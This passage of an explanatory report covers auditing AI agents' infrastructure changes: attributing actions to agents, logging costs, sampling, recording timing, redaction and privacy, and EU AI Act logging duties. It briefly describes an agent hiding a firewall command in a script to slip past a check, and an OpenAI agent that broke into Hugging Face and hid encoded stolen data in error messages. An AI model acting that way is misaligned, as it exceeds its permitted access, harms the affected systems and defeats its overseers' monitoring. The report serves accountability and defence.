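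In the third, the researchers tried to identify agents after the logs were gone. Their method hides a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. After the researchers removed every agent identifier, the method scored 21.5% to 24.5% on a measure of attribution by agent, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this score is weak evidence unless the measure is stricter than a simple share of correct answers. The method also needs text that the agent wrote with the pattern switched on, and a one-line firewall command would contain very little text.

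Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves, and they acknowledge that they haven't carried out a complete audit of any deployed system. The studies show that some parts of such an audit are practical, but they don't show that the five conditions are sufficient.

They also argue that ordinary observability (the traces and dashboards that companies already use) is not enough. A dashboard can display every prompt and tool name without recording approvals or the caller's identity, or protecting the records from edits. An operator would see that something happened but could not establish whether it broke a rule or who was responsible. This is persuasive for default settings, but less so for a team that records tool arguments and approvals and sends its traces to protected storage, because that team already does much of what the framework requires.

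Nian and colleagues also answer the objection that blocking harmful actions matters more than auditing them. They argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed action needs a trace, and a person's override of a block needs a record of who made it. AEGIS supports their view that companies needn't choose between blocking and auditing, since the same check produces both the block and the record. If an agent hides the firewall command in a script and the check lets it through, an investigator would start with the record of that call.

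## What recording agent actions costs in money, speed and privacy

If the company had stored the whole session in which the agent opened port 5432, an investigator could read the engineer's instruction, the command and any approval in a few minutes. But nobody knows in advance which session will matter, so the company has to decide how much of every session to keep. More detail takes more storage, and some of that detail will be passwords, customers' data and employees' private remarks.

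### The price of 200,000 tool calls a day

Suppose a company's agents run 500 sessions a day with 400 tool calls each, or 200,000 calls a day. A short record of each call, with the time, session ID, tool name and arguments, might take 5 KB, or 1 GB a day in total. A record that also includes the full context (all the input the model received before making the call) might take 200 KB, or 40 GB a day.

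*Amazon CloudWatch*, AWS's price list for its monitoring service, gives typical US rates. AWS charges $0.50 per gigabyte to take in logs and $0.03 a month for each gigabyte stored after compression. In AWS's example, compression shrinks logs to a fifth of their size. Scanning logs for sensitive data and masking it costs $0.12 per gigabyte. AWS also charges $0.10 per 100,000 CloudTrail data events. The table assumes that each tool call causes one data event and that the company keeps each day's logs for 180 days.

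| Cost of 180 days of records | 5 KB a call | 200 KB a call |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 180 GB | 7,200 GB |
| Taking in the logs | $90 | $3,600 |
| Storing them | $6 | $259 |
| Masking sensitive data | $22 | $864 |
| Data events | $36 | $36 |
| Total | $154 | $4,759 |

These totals exclude the cost of searches, CloudTrail file storage and the staff who run the system. They come to about 0.2 cents per session for short records and 5 cents for full ones, so the storage bill is a weak reason for a company of this size to record too little.

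Real volumes may be higher. In its test of coding agents, Kovrr found that Codex produced 2.7 MB of telemetry for a four-step task, or about 675 KB a step. At that rate, 200,000 calls a day would produce 135 GB, and ingesting 180 days of logs would cost about $12,150.

Much of a full record is repetition, because the model receives the earlier conversation again with each call. Logging software that stores each message once and then refers to it by an identifier can remove most of the repeated text without losing evidence. The software also has to record when the agent's software summarized or dropped older messages, or the investigator won't know what text the model received in later calls.

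The $36 for data events covers only the agents' own calls. If the company turns on data events for all its file storage, it also pays for file reads by every other program. In one of AWS's examples, 300 million data events cost $300 a month. At that rate, a business with 100 billion file reads a month would pay $100,000.

Recording data events only for the resources that matter is much cheaper than recording them for every resource. For the triggered-function route, the company needs a record of each call to the function that opens ports. If that function runs 10,000 times a month, recording every call costs one cent a month. The company should also record data events for the storage that holds programs' settings files.

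AWS provides the first copy of management events free but charges $2.00 per 100,000 events for further copies, 20 times the price of data events. A company can avoid this charge by making only one copy and sending it straight to the protected log account.

### Why sampling fails for attribution

Companies that trace software to find slow requests usually keep only a random sample of the traces. Google's Dapper, the 2010 system that modern tracing descends from, kept one trace in 1,024, according to Kovrr. Sampling suits this work because performance problems recur. If a fault slows 10,000 requests a day, a sample of one in 1,000 will contain about ten of them, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none.

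Someone investigating the open port needs the record of one particular session. If the company keeps one session in 1,000, the chance that it kept that one is 0.1%. Matching records from two programs is also harder when each program samples independently. If an agent's software and an MCP server each keep 10% of their traces this way, both traces survive for only 1% of calls. The programs can avoid this by sharing one sampling decision.

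Sampling doesn't always save much money. In an AWS example, an application receives 2,000 requests an hour and records 10% of them as traces, for 24 cents a month. Recording every request would cost about $7 a month at the same rates.

CloudTrail can also condense data events into five-minute summaries of access frequency, error rates and the most common actions. These summaries could be used to trigger alarms for unusual activity, but they don't replace the record of each request. AWS charges for them in addition to the data events.

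One compromise is to keep every write (a call that changes something) and only a sample of the reads. AWS's *Costs for Insights events* gives an example with 300,000 management events, of which 270,000 are reads. Keeping all the writes and a tenth of the reads would leave 57,000 events, or 19% of the total. AWS chose those numbers to illustrate a bill, but an agent investigating a fault probably also reads far more often than it writes.

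Investigators may still need the missing reads. The investigator who corrected for the laptop's wrong clock needed the agent's listing of the firewall rules. If the agent's software had kept a record of only one read in ten, that listing would have had a 90% chance of being lost.

Keeping a short record of every read works better than keeping a full record of a few. Suppose nine in ten of the 200,000 daily calls are reads:

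```
every write in full, one read in ten in full:   4.0 + 3.6 = 7.6 GB a day
every write in full, every read at 5 KB:        4.0 + 0.9 = 4.9 GB a day
```

Short records of every read take less space, and no call goes missing.

The software has to tell reads from writes, which is hard when the command is "bash fix.sh". It should treat any command it can't classify as a write. It should also record some reads in full, because an agent that reads a stored password can do harm without changing a setting.

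### Recording before the action or after it

With synchronous recording, the agent's software sends a record to the log and runs the command only after the log confirms it. With asynchronous recording, the software puts the record in a buffer, runs the command immediately and sends the buffer's contents to the log later.

Synchronous recording delays an agent only slightly. If the log takes 20 milliseconds to confirm each record, a session with 400 tool calls takes 8 seconds longer. The same session spends around 47 minutes waiting for the model if each reply takes about 7 seconds, as in the earlier trace. Kernel monitoring can slow an agent more than synchronous recording does.

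Outages are a more serious problem. A log service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and no agent can act during those minutes. The fault that takes down the log may also take down the service the agent is supposed to repair. A full disk on the log server would also stop every agent.

Asynchronous recording lets agents keep working through a logging outage, but the company loses buffered records if the machine crashes or the buffer overflows. The lost records are more likely than average to be important. For example, an agent that mistakenly blocks outgoing traffic cuts off its own machine's connection to the log, and if someone then replaces the machine, the record of the mistake is lost.

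A wrong setting can have the same effect for much longer. For example, if a company forgets to turn on forwarding in its own GitLab AI Gateway, its agents may keep working without any events appearing in the dashboard.

For most changes, a reasonable compromise is to write the record to the machine's own disk before the command runs and forward it afterward. The record then survives an agent crash or a network failure, but not the loss of the disk or deletion by the agent. For the few changes that could do serious harm, the software can wait for the remote log to confirm the record before running the command. If four of a session's 400 calls are in that group, the wait adds less than a tenth of a second to the session.

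A record made before the action proves only that the agent was about to act, so the software needs to add a second record with the result. If that record is missing, CloudTrail can still show whether the port opened.

Companies that require synchronous recording also need a rule for emergencies. For example, a named person could allow an agent to work without the remote log for 30 minutes, and the software could record that permission locally.

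### Secrets, personal data and employees' work

A full session record includes whatever the agent read. An agent diagnosing a failed database connection may print a settings file containing the database password, then run a query that returns customers' names and addresses. If the agent's software records that output, the log holds a copy of the password outside the system meant to protect it, for as long as the company keeps the log.

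Collecting many sessions in one place makes the log worth stealing. At 500 sessions a day, a log kept for 180 days holds 90,000 sessions. If 1% of them include a working credential, a thief who gets into the log finds 900 such sessions. Tamper-evident storage does not stop anyone from reading the log.

Session logs also reveal how people work. Readers of GitLab's report can filter agent sessions by date and by the employee who started them, and each row shows the project, the start time and the number of events. An investigator needs the employee filter to find the engineer behind a change, but a manager could also use it to compare how much two engineers rely on agents, or to look for mistakes in someone's prompts. Engineers who expect this may move their work to a personal account or an unapproved agent, and the logs would then record less of what agents do.

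GitLab limits the report to people with the Owner role in the top-level group. That keeps out most colleagues, but an owner may also be a manager, so the role alone doesn't prevent the report from being used for supervision as well as investigation.

### What each protection removes from the evidence

**Redaction** replaces sensitive text with a marker, such as "[password]". An investigator rarely needs the password itself but may need to know which of several keys the agent used. Removing a key's value but keeping its name preserves that information.

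Redacting logs too broadly can remove the evidence an investigator needs most. European law can treat network addresses as personal data, so a company might remove every address from its logs. An agent's firewall command would then read "--cidr [address]", and an investigator couldn't tell from the log whether it admitted one machine or the whole internet. The redaction rule should remove addresses that identify people, such as a laptop's, and keep the ones in firewall rules.

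Redaction also misses secrets in unfamiliar forms. According to Kovrr, the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face had split and encoded the data it took and hidden some of it in error messages. A first search of the captured data found a handful of secrets, and a second that reproduced the agent's encoding found about four times as many. A filter that looks for ordinary passwords would have left most of those secrets in the log. When a scan finds a working credential, the company should replace it as well as mask it, since copies may exist elsewhere.

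**Hashing** replaces a value with its fingerprint. An investigator can still see that the same key appeared in two sessions, but can't read the key. Hashing prevents partial matches, and an investigator can learn how many addresses a hashed range covers only by guessing the range and comparing hashes.

When there are few possible values, an attacker can also reverse a plain hash by guessing. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and a computer can hash all of them quickly. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

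Pseudonyms replace the engineer's name in the logs with a code, and a separate table links codes to people. This suits attribution well, because an investigator can match the agent, session and command before learning who the engineer was. Looking up the name takes longer than reading it in the log, and if someone deletes the table, investigators can no longer use the logs to connect the change to a person.

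**Access limits** preserve the evidence but slow the investigation. Someone who finds the open port at 3 a.m. may have to wait for permission to read the prompt. The company also needs a second approver in case the usual one started the agent. The delay is shorter if responders can see short records immediately and have to give a reason only for full prompts.

Deleting personal data can conflict with append-only storage and hash chains, which are meant to prevent or expose deletions. A company can put only a keyed hash of each prompt in the chain and store the text elsewhere, so that it can delete the text without breaking the chain. After the deletion, an investigator can still tell that a prompt existed but can't read it.

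### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs from "high-risk" AI systems. Most agents that change cloud settings are probably outside that group, and the logging duties don't apply to anyone yet. Three articles matter:

- **Article 12** covers the system's design. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
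- **Article 19** covers providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, subject to other law such as data protection, according to a guide from the software vendor Flux Point Studios.
- **Article 26** covers deployers, the organizations that use the system. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, explains that they must keep logs for a suitable period of at least six months.

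Six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days, so the 180 days in the storage example would fall one to four days short. Flux Point Studios also warns that a system often outlasts a contract with an outside logging service. A company that relies on such a service should make sure it can take its logs when the contract ends.

Article 12 sets a detailed minimum for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. The article doesn't list the fields that an infrastructure agent would have to record.

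The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

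High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterward. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

For a cloud agent, the most relevant part of Annex III is critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) require that the AI system be a safety component and that a member state has formally identified the organization using it as critical. Cloud and data-center companies can be identified this way. But the draft's example of a high-risk system in a cloud data center is a system that controls fire alarms. The draft excludes tools that handle trouble tickets, optimize a network or are used only for cybersecurity from the high-risk group.

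On that reading, the agent that opened port 5432 is not high-risk, even though it exposed a database. A monitor that only detects such changes is not high-risk either.

An agent that can affect physical safety is harder to classify. The July regulation excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation or efficiency, but a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that adjusts the control settings of a designated water company might therefore be covered, even if its seller describes it as an automation tool. The Commission published its draft in May, before that wording became law.

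Having an engineer approve each command wouldn't by itself take such an agent out of the high-risk group. Dividing the work among several agents wouldn't either, because under the draft, linked agents that share a high-risk purpose are assessed as one system.

The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The European Commission says the examples are not exhaustive.

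How much a covered system must log is also debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is an interpretation, since Article 12 doesn't mention delegation, but it fits the case of the open port, where a log of tool calls alone wouldn't show whether the engineer had approved access from every address.

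Companies outside the AI Act may still have reasons to keep logs. Kovrr points out that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, includes event logs among its controls, and that MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, recommends logging agents' actions. But a company whose agents aren't high-risk can't cite the Act to justify keeping employees' prompts for six months, so it needs another justification under data protection law.

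### Choosing what to record

How much to record should depend on how much harm a change could do and how hard it would be to undo, whether or not the AI Act covers the agent. The open port warrants the most detailed records, because closing it doesn't recover data that has already been copied.

An agent's session can begin with harmless reads and end with a dangerous change, so the agent's software should hold the full context temporarily and save it if the agent attempts a high-stakes action. A company should keep its audit logs for at least as long as its agents' records. Kovrr notes that if a company keeps agent logs for six months but cloud logs for 90 days, an investigator can compare the two for only 90 days.

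The periods below are starting points, and a law or contract may require longer or shorter ones.

| Stakes | Examples | What to record | How to record and keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading ordinary settings; changing a test network with no real data | Time, agent, session ID, tool and arguments, with secrets removed | Asynchronously; 30 days |
| Medium | Changing a production timeout or another setting that is easy to restore | The low-stakes fields, plus the engineer's instruction, the old and new values, and the result | On local disk before the command runs, then in the remote log; six months |
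| High | Granting permissions, opening a database port, deleting a backup, changing log settings | The medium-stakes fields, plus the full context, process records, any approval and exactly what the approver saw | In the remote log before the command runs, with tamper-evident storage and restricted access to prompts; one year |
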